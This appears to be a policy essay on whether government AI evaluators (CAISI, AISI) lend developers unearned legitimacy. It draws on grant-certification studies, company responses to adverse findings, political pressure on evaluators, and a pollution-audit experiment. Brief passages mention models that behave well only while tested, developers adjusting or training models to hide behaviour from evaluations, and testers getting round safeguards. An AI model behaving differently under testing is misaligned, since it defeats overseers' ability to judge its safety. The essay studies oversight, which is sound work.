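A European Union research programme gave some small companies a certificate but no grant. Between 2014 and 2017, small companies submitted 14,904 applications for its grants, which averaged €1.6 million. Four experts scored each proposal, and those with at least 12 points out of 15 qualified for funding. The budget covered only some of these, and the rest received a "Seal of Excellence", a public certificate meant to help them find money elsewhere.

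*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared the lowest-ranked companies with a seal to the highest-ranked companies without one. The seal made no reliable difference to investment, patents, growth or survival. The grants themselves more than doubled a company's chance of attracting private investors.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of an official mark of quality on its own. But the seal may have been an unusually weak signal. In an average competition, about 36 per cent of applicants got the seal and 7 per cent got the money, so the seal suggested that a company was respectable but not exceptional. It also revealed that the company had lost the competition. Santoleri and colleagues thought it unlikely that investors had simply not heard of the seal. A famous agency's name might still have a larger effect.

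### Health grants and digital companies

Research on health grants seems to contradict these results. *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2005) studied 2,855 companies that won grants from the US health department between 1983 and 1996. Winning a second-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of getting its first venture capital, even after accounting for the grant amount and the company's patents and location. The paper describes this as consistent with certification.

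Toole and Czarnitzki's method is weaker than Howell's. They had no data on companies outside the programme and did not compare near-winners with near-losers. Companies that reached the second stage had passed a feasibility study and another review, so they were probably better than those that dropped out. Toole and Czarnitzki call their results suggestive rather than definitive.

The two studies also disagree less than their terms suggest, because in both accounts investors respond to what a company has demonstrated. Toole and Czarnitzki thought investors were unlikely to back a company just because government reviewers had approved its proposal. In their account, a grant certifies a company by giving it time to show that its technology works and that somebody will buy it. Howell describes much the same process and calls it prototyping.

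Some health investors seem to value the review itself. Bio.News' *BIO 2025*, an article from the biotechnology industry's trade association, reports that the head of Boehringer Ingelheim's US venture fund takes companies with these grants seriously because the National Institutes of Health vetted them first. She is one investor, and the publication promotes the industry, but nearly all the energy investors said the opposite. Vetting may matter more in medicine, where an investor can't easily judge the science and a prototype may take years.

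Fini, Perkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Are public subsidies effective for university spinoffs?*, examined 531 companies founded between 2000 and 2013 to sell technology from the University of California. They matched companies that had won one kind of federal grant with similar companies that had not. Overall, the grants did not discernibly help companies raise venture capital. They helped biotechnology, energy and other non-digital companies do so, but made venture capital less likely for digital companies. Frontier AI developers have more in common with software companies than with biotechnology or energy companies.

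Fini and colleagues suggest that investors may see a software company's need for a grant as a bad sign, an effect they call negative certification. Applying for a grant also takes months, which hurts more in a fast-moving market. Their sample is small, and they caution that other studies need to confirm the result. If the result holds, a government connection can reduce trust in a company as well as increase it.

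### From small companies to AI developers

These findings apply only partly to large AI companies. A $150,000 grant can determine whether a six-person company builds a prototype, but it would be trivial to OpenAI. Developers don't compete for a prize from CAISI or AISI, and submitting a model for testing does not suggest that a company is short of money. So neither the benefit of the cash nor the stigma of needing it should apply.

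Investors in these studies were also judging whether a company would make money, and an unsafe model can be profitable. Investors in a frontier developer may care about government testing mainly because the government can interrupt sales, as it did when export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for most of June 2026. A favourable test might raise a company's value without convincing any investor that its safety claims were true.

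Professional investors are probably less influenced by an agency's name than the public is, because they can hire engineers, demand confidential documents and refuse to invest until they are satisfied. Most people who read a safety claim can do none of these things, so they may rely on the agency's name even if experienced investors ignore it. However, an investor can watch a wave generator produce electricity, while no demonstration can show that a model will never deceive its users. Even experts may therefore rely on an agency's reputation when they have no better evidence.

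Public money helped energy companies mainly by funding tests whose results investors could examine. This is the finding in this research most likely to apply to AI. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a published evaluation detailed enough for an outsider to judge.

The Energy Department disclaims any role as a certifier. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report written for the department, has a notice at the front stating that a reference to a commercial product does not necessarily imply government endorsement. Federal reports often carry such notices, but a company's press release about the department does not have to.

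### What companies did with bad findings

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations describes them as a source of "additional evidence for claims" about what models can do and how well safeguards work. If a good result supports a safety claim, a bad result should count against it until the company has dealt with the problem. A company's response to a bad result is therefore a fair test of how seriously it takes its evaluators.

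Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports for a Belfer Center study. They kept only adverse findings that concerned a model or developer they could identify and that might indicate a credible hazard under AI companies' own published safety frameworks.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
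| Of these 211, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these 179, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Of these 179, findings without one | 154 |

Only a specific measure counted as a response, so a general statement about taking safety seriously would not have been enough.

The result is harder to dismiss because the researchers used the companies' own frameworks rather than a standard no company had accepted. But those frameworks may also be part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. A company can more easily leave a finding unanswered if its framework doesn't specify which findings require an answer. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI,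 so its grades are not neutral, but outsiders can check whether a framework contains a threshold.

These totals combine findings from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, so they can't show whether companies respond more often to governments. They may, because CAISI and AISI often have direct contact with a developer before release, while a university team may publish its results without speaking to the company. OpenAI's quick repair of the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent seems to be the kind of response the study was designed to find. But OpenAI chose to publicise that case, and one success is little evidence of how often companies act on what governments tell them.

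Government testers have also published findings that outsiders cannot follow up. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes how AISI tested four leading models for skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and acting as agents, examined their safeguards, and reported the results without naming the models. Anonymity may have persuaded developers to cooperate. But it also let each developer truthfully say that AISI had tested its model, while readers could not learn which model had done worst or whether its developer had changed anything.

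### Did companies fix problems quietly?

The main objection to the study is that it misses repairs that companies don't announce, and companies have good reasons for keeping quiet. Announcing a repair can draw attackers to older versions that still have the flaw. A company may have already known about the weakness and see no reason to credit an outsider, or it may have replaced the model by the time the report appeared. Some findings may also be wrong, in which case the company is right to do nothing, though it could still explain why.

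A rough calculation shows how many findings companies would have had to fix quietly for the objection to hold. If they dealt with half of the 154 findings that had no public response, as well as the 25 that had one, they would have dealt with 102 of 179, or 57 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would have had to fix 136 of the 154 without any traceable public statement. The first figure is plausible, but the second would mean that companies that advertise their safety work had hidden nearly all of their best examples.

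If companies fix problems quietly, their models are safer than the study suggests, and some of the trust people place in them is deserved. But the public still can't tell a company that quietly fixed a flaw from one that ignored it, so people who trust both equally are relying on reputation.

The count could also be too high, because a company's documented response may not work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they were effective. The article also objects that companies have no duty to listen to government evaluators. It is a commentary arguing for stronger rules, but the missing test is a gap whether or not one accepts that argument. Without a second test, a company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is an unverified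 safety claim.

A low response rate does not by itself prove that companies borrow legitimacy, because a company could ignore an evaluator's findings and never mention the evaluator in public. That would be careless, but it would not win the company unearned trust. To establish borrowing, researchers would need to check whether companies praise or cite the evaluators whose warnings they leave unanswered. The Future of Life Institute comes close when it contrasts reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. But that contrast concerns safety promises in general, not what the companies say about government testers.

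### What lawmakers and officials did

The evidence about policymakers is very thin. It consists of one count of how often they used evaluators' findings, two federal proposals that Congress has not passed, and a few official decisions with several possible causes. None of it measures whether an agency's involvement makes a lawmaker more likely to believe a company.

According to the Belfer Center study, policymakers responded to 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action in only one case. They may have failed to respond to the other 171 because they never heard of them, lacked the legal power to act, thought the evidence was weak, or assumed that the company and the testers were already dealing with the problem. Only the last explanation would indicate misplaced trust, and the figures don't show which explanations apply.

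Official decisions are slightly more informative. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises about its future conduct, and the evaluation he mentioned concerned diversion risks. This is the best-documented decision of its kind, and it shows an official accepting a company's promises when his own department had done some of the testing. It doesn't show him accepting the company's safety claims because an agency had tested the model.

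Buying decisions are similarly hard to interpret. The General Services Administration's agreement with CAISI suggests that at least some officials who buy AI want to rely on government tests. But a buyer who relies on CAISI's results is trusting CAISI, whereas borrowed legitimacy would mean accepting the company's word, without reading the results, because CAISI had been involved.

Statements in hearings or by ministers would be more direct evidence, but the speakers may have other motives. A legislator who cites a testing agreement as a reason not to regulate may have opposed regulation long before it was signed. A minister who praises a company's cooperation may be hoping for its investment, which was a main subject of the British government's memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. The clearest case would be a politician who supported binding rules and then cited a testing agreement as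 the reason for changing position. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing what the same people said before and after August 2024, when the first American agreements began.

### Proposals to license evaluators

The two federal proposals of 2026 suggest that at least some lawmakers do not think voluntary partnerships are enough. Both rely on independent verification organisations, private expert bodies that would need a licence to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would make CAISI the main licensing body for organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require large developers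 to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Several states have already passed their own laws on audits or evaluators.

The bill, which would require assessments twice a year, is weak evidence against the idea that testing partnerships have made Congress complacent. Lawmakers who trusted companies because of their existing agreements with CAISI would have little reason to demand such frequent assessments. But the bill's sponsors may be unusually worried about AI, and members who feel reassured have no need to introduce bills, so complacency would be hard to detect from a list of bills.

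The proposals show confidence in the agencies. Their drafters chose a department that already had a testing centre instead of creating a new regulator. That may reflect respect for CAISI's work, or just that it already exists and a new body would take years to build. Kalkar and colleagues note that in many of the federal and state measures, lawmakers acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI systems or the evaluators themselves, and fall back on existing guidance. Lawmakers would therefore be asking CAISI to judge evaluators' competence before anyone has fully defined their task.

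Licensing would also create a new way to borrow legitimacy. A company can now announce that CAISI tested its model. Under either proposal, it could announce that a "federally licensed" organisation had done so, and readers might think the government had judged the model when it had judged only the evaluator. An evaluator's licence would be good evidence that a model is safe only if the licensing body rejected weak evaluators and withdrew licences from those that missed serious problems.

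The licensing body's independence therefore matters, and it is already in doubt. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House with influence over licences could favour evaluators that were lenient with friendly companies, or exclude those it disliked. Exclusion is plausible because, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has many members who worry about AI. A government licence might protect such evaluators from accusations of bias, or it might give their opponents a way to exclude them.

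Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule that would limit borrowed legitimacy under any of these schemes: a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and never to a developer, model family or brand. A new version would need a new review. A company could still advertise a favourable assessment of one model, but could not use it to vouch for the next. Kalkar and all three colleagues belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, so they have an interest in expanding it, but their rule would restrict what evaluators' customers could claim.

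## Case reports from the American and British government evaluators

CAISI and AISI are ordinary units of government departments, and in 2025 the politicians in charge renamed both by announcement. Neither has the legal protection that lets a central bank defy the government, and both need companies' permission to test unreleased models. A company can pressure either evaluator directly, by withholding a model, or indirectly, through politicians who want its investment. Politicians may also have their own reasons to interfere.

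Most of what outsiders know about this pressure comes from official announcements, a few news reports, and anonymous former officials.

### CAISI's new mission

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, its emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic", and the centre's mission statement supports this. According to NIST, the centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and it focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

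An agency that is both a contact point and a tester has to stay on good terms with companies it sometimes has to embarrass. Limiting its work to "demonstrable" risks is sensible for a small staff, but could exclude risks that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

Some people who worry about AI risks welcomed the change. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, praised the centre's focus on security flaws and model evaluation. He thought lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority. It has little of either, with a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's and no power to compel testing. Serious testing has continued despite the change of mission. Developers still often give the centre models with the safeguards removed,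 under agreements it renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, who had previously worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that relays American reporting, reports that sources told the Washington Post the administration pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which it was fighting at the time. A November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, describes the departure as a firing.

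An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule might also have kept Burns out of the job, since the head of the centre oversees tests of Anthropic's models. But officials would normally apply such a rule before hiring someone, and to former employees of every developer. If the sources are right, the administration objected to one company. Anyone who took the job afterwards had reason to think that seeming friendly to Anthropic was risky, which could bias the centre against a company as easily as lobbying could bias it in favour of one.

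Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over CAISI in April and resigned in July. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that the public got no reason for the resignation. A Commerce Department official indicated that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already looking at candidates, and the department expected to name one within weeks. Raman was still acting head nearly sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its report.

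The official explanation is plausible, because Fall was an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary before taking the job, and departments often lend out advisers to cover a sudden gap. If it is true, Fall's exit is not evidence of a dispute over findings. The vacancy still weakens the centre, because Raman also has to run all of NIST and has less time than a full-time director would to defend an unwelcome report.

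The centre's standing within the government also seems to have slipped. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software flaws. The Commerce Department takes part, but the announcement did not name CAISI as a participant, Сизов reports, citing CNBC. One of the centre's main tasks is testing how well AI models can exploit software flaws.

### What the centre still publishes

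On 10 June, Hsiao (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the Trump administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Later that month, Anthropic said publicly that CAISI's researchers had found Claude Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

If the Journal's story is right, Anthropic was free to advertise the centre's opinion of its safeguards while the centre was barred from publishing its own account of the model's capabilities. The reported order covered capabilities, so the centre may still have been free to publish on safeguards, but it did not publish a report to accompany Anthropic's sentence.

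The centre has published some work since the reported order, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, that the centre issued after the reported order, along with advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. It also lists joint work with AISI and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do, which is open for comment until February 2027.

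Since the centre changed its name in June 2025, every entry in the list that identifies the model assessed is about a model from a Chinese company, either DeepSeek or Z.ai. The centre's published reports on named American models date from late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The shortage of public findings about American models therefore began well before the reported order, which may have formalised an existing practice.

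The difference has innocent explanations, since the centre can test the Chinese models without a company's permission and has few trade secrets to protect. But the centre's duties include securing American dominance of technical standards, which also gives it an interest in publicising the flaws of Chinese models and keeping quiet about those of American ones.

The content of the reports counts against the idea that they are propaganda. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable openly downloadable model when it was released. It rated the model's overall ability on a par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability on a par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. According to a NIST summary, the model also seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese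 open models the centre had tested, though anyone who runs it on their own computers can get round its safeguards. A body that tailored its findings to please the administration would be unlikely to report that a Chinese company was only months behind. Any pressure on the centre appears to affect which reports it publishes more than their contents.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

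An informal request creates few of the documents that a formal transfer would, so Congress has less to ask about. Staff who receive such a request also have to guess what happens if they refuse. A director with a secure position could refuse on their behalf, but the centre had no permanent director.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that the president had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. So the government has not publicly confirmed or denied the new reporting line, and the only evidence for it is still the accounts of two unnamed people, with no published document to support them.

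OpenAI is among those who want a stronger centre, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request is consistent with two motives. A developer with careful safeguards benefits from a competent tester that can expose careless rivals, and any developer that cites the tester's name benefits when the tester becomes better known.

### Executive Order 14409

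CAISI leads only the government's unclassified evaluations. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, classified assessment of how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. A small group of national security officials builds the classified tests. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

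The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a score of 60 and a model scores 62. The director could exempt the model by raising the threshold to 65. There might be a good technical reason, such as a flaw in the test, or the developer might have complained about the delay. If a different official set the threshold, the director would have to persuade that official. As things stand, one person can make both decisions, and outsiders would not see either threshold.

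There is good reason for secrecy, because a published test would reveal which kinds of attack worry the government most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy does not require giving one official both powers. Two bodies with security clearance could divide them without publishing anything, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes such an arrangement.

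The NSA also belongs to the defence department, which buys AI from several developers and has been in court with one of them. The agency has its own uses for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Some of these interests conflict, so it's hard to predict whom a biased decision would favour.

Outsiders have learned little more about the testing framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under freedom of information law, and in September the government released 132 pages. Marcus judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

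A covered model is one that is good at hacking, so a developer's announcement that its model went through the federal framework would not mean the model had passed anything.

### AISI and its department

AISI has been more stable than its American counterpart, with more money and fewer publicly known changes of leadership. Its conflict of interest comes from its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain.

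A single government press release from February 2025 shows both roles. ADS, a trade association for the aerospace and defence industries, reprinted it as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The release begins with the institute's new name and its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It then announces a partnership with Anthropic to explore AI in public services, and the government's hope for similar agreements with other leading companies. In the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

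Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said that the institute's work "won't change". It may not have, but according to the release, a revitalised institute will also "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Public confidence ought to depend on what the testers find, and a minister who has promised in advance that it will rise has reason to be disappointed by a bad result.

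Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, responded that superficial testing could give AI systems a "clean chit" (a clean bill of health) before they were ready for use in defence. She argued that evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. The press release is evidence that the government's publicity didn't keep the two separate. It doesn't show whether the same people handle investment and testing, since a department can publicise both together but assign them to separate teams.

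### Access by consent

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of how AISI's dependence on companies affects its work. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise "early or priority access" to their models. Officials then had to work out what the phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them study the models more deeply than they could by sending questions. The companies would not consider this, since anyone with the weights can copy the model.

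The government dropped the request. Officials concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They also thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it is hard to avoid such a relationship "in a purely voluntary regime".

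The companies had a sound security reason to refuse, and a different evaluator might have backed down too. But the episode made later results harder to interpret. Irving acknowledged that, given the institute's level of access, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could probably be done only inside the companies. So when AISI found no serious problem in that period, this may have been partly because it could not run a more searching test.

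The institute got much of what it wanted on the privacy of its tests. Its testers would use the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that employees could watch the tests and adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, though this protects the tests from interference only as long as the companies keep their word. In return, the testers kept classified information out of their questions. To test whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, for example, they could ask for the same kind of laboratory advice about a harmless one.

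Because AISI depends on companies' goodwill, they can also quietly punish it by withholding access. Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. That may have had nothing to do with earlier findings, but Anthropic did not have to explain the decision, and the institute had no legal power to insist on testing.

### Staff and the chair's investments

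AISI has recruited prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, TIME reports. Few people outside the developers have trained or attacked a frontier model, so an institute that refused to hire their former staff would struggle to test these models. However, these recruits may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are serious, or hope to return to the industry at a much higher salary. They may also have left because they distrusted their employers. The American and British governments have treated this background very differently. Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because of past work at Anthropic.

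Ian Hogarth, the investor who became the institute's first chair in June 2023, had a more direct conflict. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four of his investments as within the scope of the institute's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. The department and Hogarth agreed on several measures to manage the conflict.

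| Interest | Measure |
|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Hogarth sold them |
| Shares in Faculty, a company outside the institute's scope | Hogarth sold them anyway |
| Shares in Stability AI | Hogarth arranged to receive no personal gain from them |
| Purchases from companies in which Hogarth has a financial interest | Hogarth takes no part in the decision |
| Confidential information from the institute | Hogarth may not share it with outside interests |
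| Continuing work as a partner at Plural, an investment firm | Hogarth takes no part in its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope |

Hogarth sold his shares at their price on the date of his appointment, so that he would not profit from anything the institute did to raise their value before the sale. A simple order to sell would have allowed such a profit. If a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 at the time of sale (the figures are invented), Hogarth would have received £100,000.

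These measures are strict about Hogarth's past interests but looser about current ones. Hogarth remained a working technology investor, and the limits on decisions at Plural depend largely on Hogarth's own compliance. The limits also don't apply where the department considers Hogarth a minority, passive investor in a collective fund. Still, the department published the conflicts and the remedies, so outsiders can judge them. Outsiders have no comparable way to examine the informal pressures on either institute.

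### AISI's critical findings

AISI has published bad news about the companies it tests, which it would avoid doing if it were simply their promoter. In the November 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American testers described getting round the safeguards. They also found the model better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, a finding that could be read as an advertisement or a warning. The British government signed its partnership with Anthropic three months later, so the criticism evidently didn't ruin the relationship. AISI published its unflattering evaluation of GPT-6 Astra more than a year after the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI.

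These reports are the best evidence of AISI's independence, because each named a company that the department was courting or had already courted. But AISI published only some of its findings. According to TIME, it had tested 16 models by January 2025 and often did not disclose the results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Withholding details is reasonable when a report might teach someone how to make a weapon, but the institute could give the same reasons for withholding an embarrassing finding that would be safe to publish.

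One of AISI's unpublished tests has come to light. The institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release without telling the public, and two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it found no significant risks that were not already known. The unpublished result seems to have been fairly good, which does not fit the suspicion that AISI hides bad news. But one case is too few to say what the other unpublished results were like, and "not already known" leaves room for serious risks that the testers had seen in other models.

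### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A government can also withdraw its support for a developer for reasons unrelated to safety tests. In February 2026, seven months after its award to Anthropic, the US defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

The dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Neither side relied on an evaluation that found Claude more dangerous than before.

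Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

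The majority's reasoning shows how differently a military buyer and a safety evaluator can view a developer's continued control over a model. A military buyer worries that the supplier might change or disable the model during an operation. A safety evaluator usually wants the developer to keep some control so that it can repair a safeguard when somebody finds a way round it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

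Different parts of the government also acted on different views of the company. In April, Hsiao's outlet, DIGITIMES, reported that American security agencies were adopting Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation two months earlier. In June, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had praised its safeguards. Neither the Pentagon's award nor the designation was about whether Claude was safe. A reader who took the award as a sign of safety should, by the same logic, have taken the designation as a sign that Claude had become unsafe.

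If the Washington Post's sources are right about Burns, Anthropic's dispute with a military customer also helped decide who would run CAISI, the centre that tests the company's models. Nobody has reported that the dispute changed a test result. But CAISI will be evaluating Anthropic's models for as long as the dispute lasts, and readers cannot easily tell whether it has influenced a harsh or generous verdict.

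### From pressure to altered findings

Case reports are useful for showing how pressure could reach an evaluator, but establishing that it changed a finding would require records that the institutes rarely publish.

| Route | Example | Record that could show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Burns's removal from CAISI | Drafts of reports from before and after the change |
| Control of publication | The reported order of June 2026 | A list of finished evaluations that nobody published |
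| Access to models | AISI's dropped request for weights | Tests that staff planned but could not run |
| A department's commercial aims | The British partnership with Anthropic | Messages between investment officials and testers |
| Personal interests | Hogarth's shares | A log of the decisions in which the chair took no part |

None of the reports about CAISI or AISI identifies a specific result that an official or a company changed. That is weak reassurance, because the most effective pressure would leave no altered result to report. A tester who expects trouble may choose an easier question at the start, and can then report the findings accurately.

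The small number of published evaluations makes it harder still to estimate how often pressure works. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If officials had softened 4 out of 40, and outsiders could examine a random 5 of the 40 and recognise any softening, there would still be a 57 per cent chance that they would find none. In practice the agency chooses what to publish, so outsiders probably see the reports that caused the least trouble.

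Journalism has the opposite bias. Reporters hear from people who have left or are unhappy, and an evaluator that resists pressure from a minister seldom makes the news. The number of press reports of interference at each institute would therefore depend more on how willing its former staff are to talk than on how independent it is.

Comparing the two institutes' findings would be more informative, since they often test the same developers' models and answer to different governments. If CAISI regularly reported fewer problems than AISI in the same version of a model, with similar access and time, political pressure would be one plausible explanation. To allow this comparison, both institutes would have to publish their results on American models, but CAISI has not published its own report on a named American model since it took its current name.

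## Independence of evaluators in aviation, medicine and pollution control

Somebody has to repeat an evaluator's measurements to find out whether pressure has changed the findings. Nobody has published such a check on CAISI or AISI. Economists ran one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, then tested whether a different system would make the auditors more honest.

### Auditors that factories chose and paid

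Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

This system already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI evaluators. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the board recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off any firm that filed false reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable.

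Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a separate report for the study's funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

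The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers worked with the board and chose 233 plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
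- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains in both groups.

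### What the new system changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, which were legal but not suspiciously low, for 73 per cent of plants, when only 19 per cent were actually in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported far more plants just below the particle limit than the repeat visits showed, so some false reporting continued.

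The most useful result for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 firms worked in both groups of plants. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups, its auditors were still much less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. If AI evaluators respond in the same way, controlling who can hire, pay and drop the evaluators will protect their findings more than checking where their staff used to work.

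The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

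The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10 per cent of the board's actions when a reading was below one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of these penalties, and those plants reduced their pollution.

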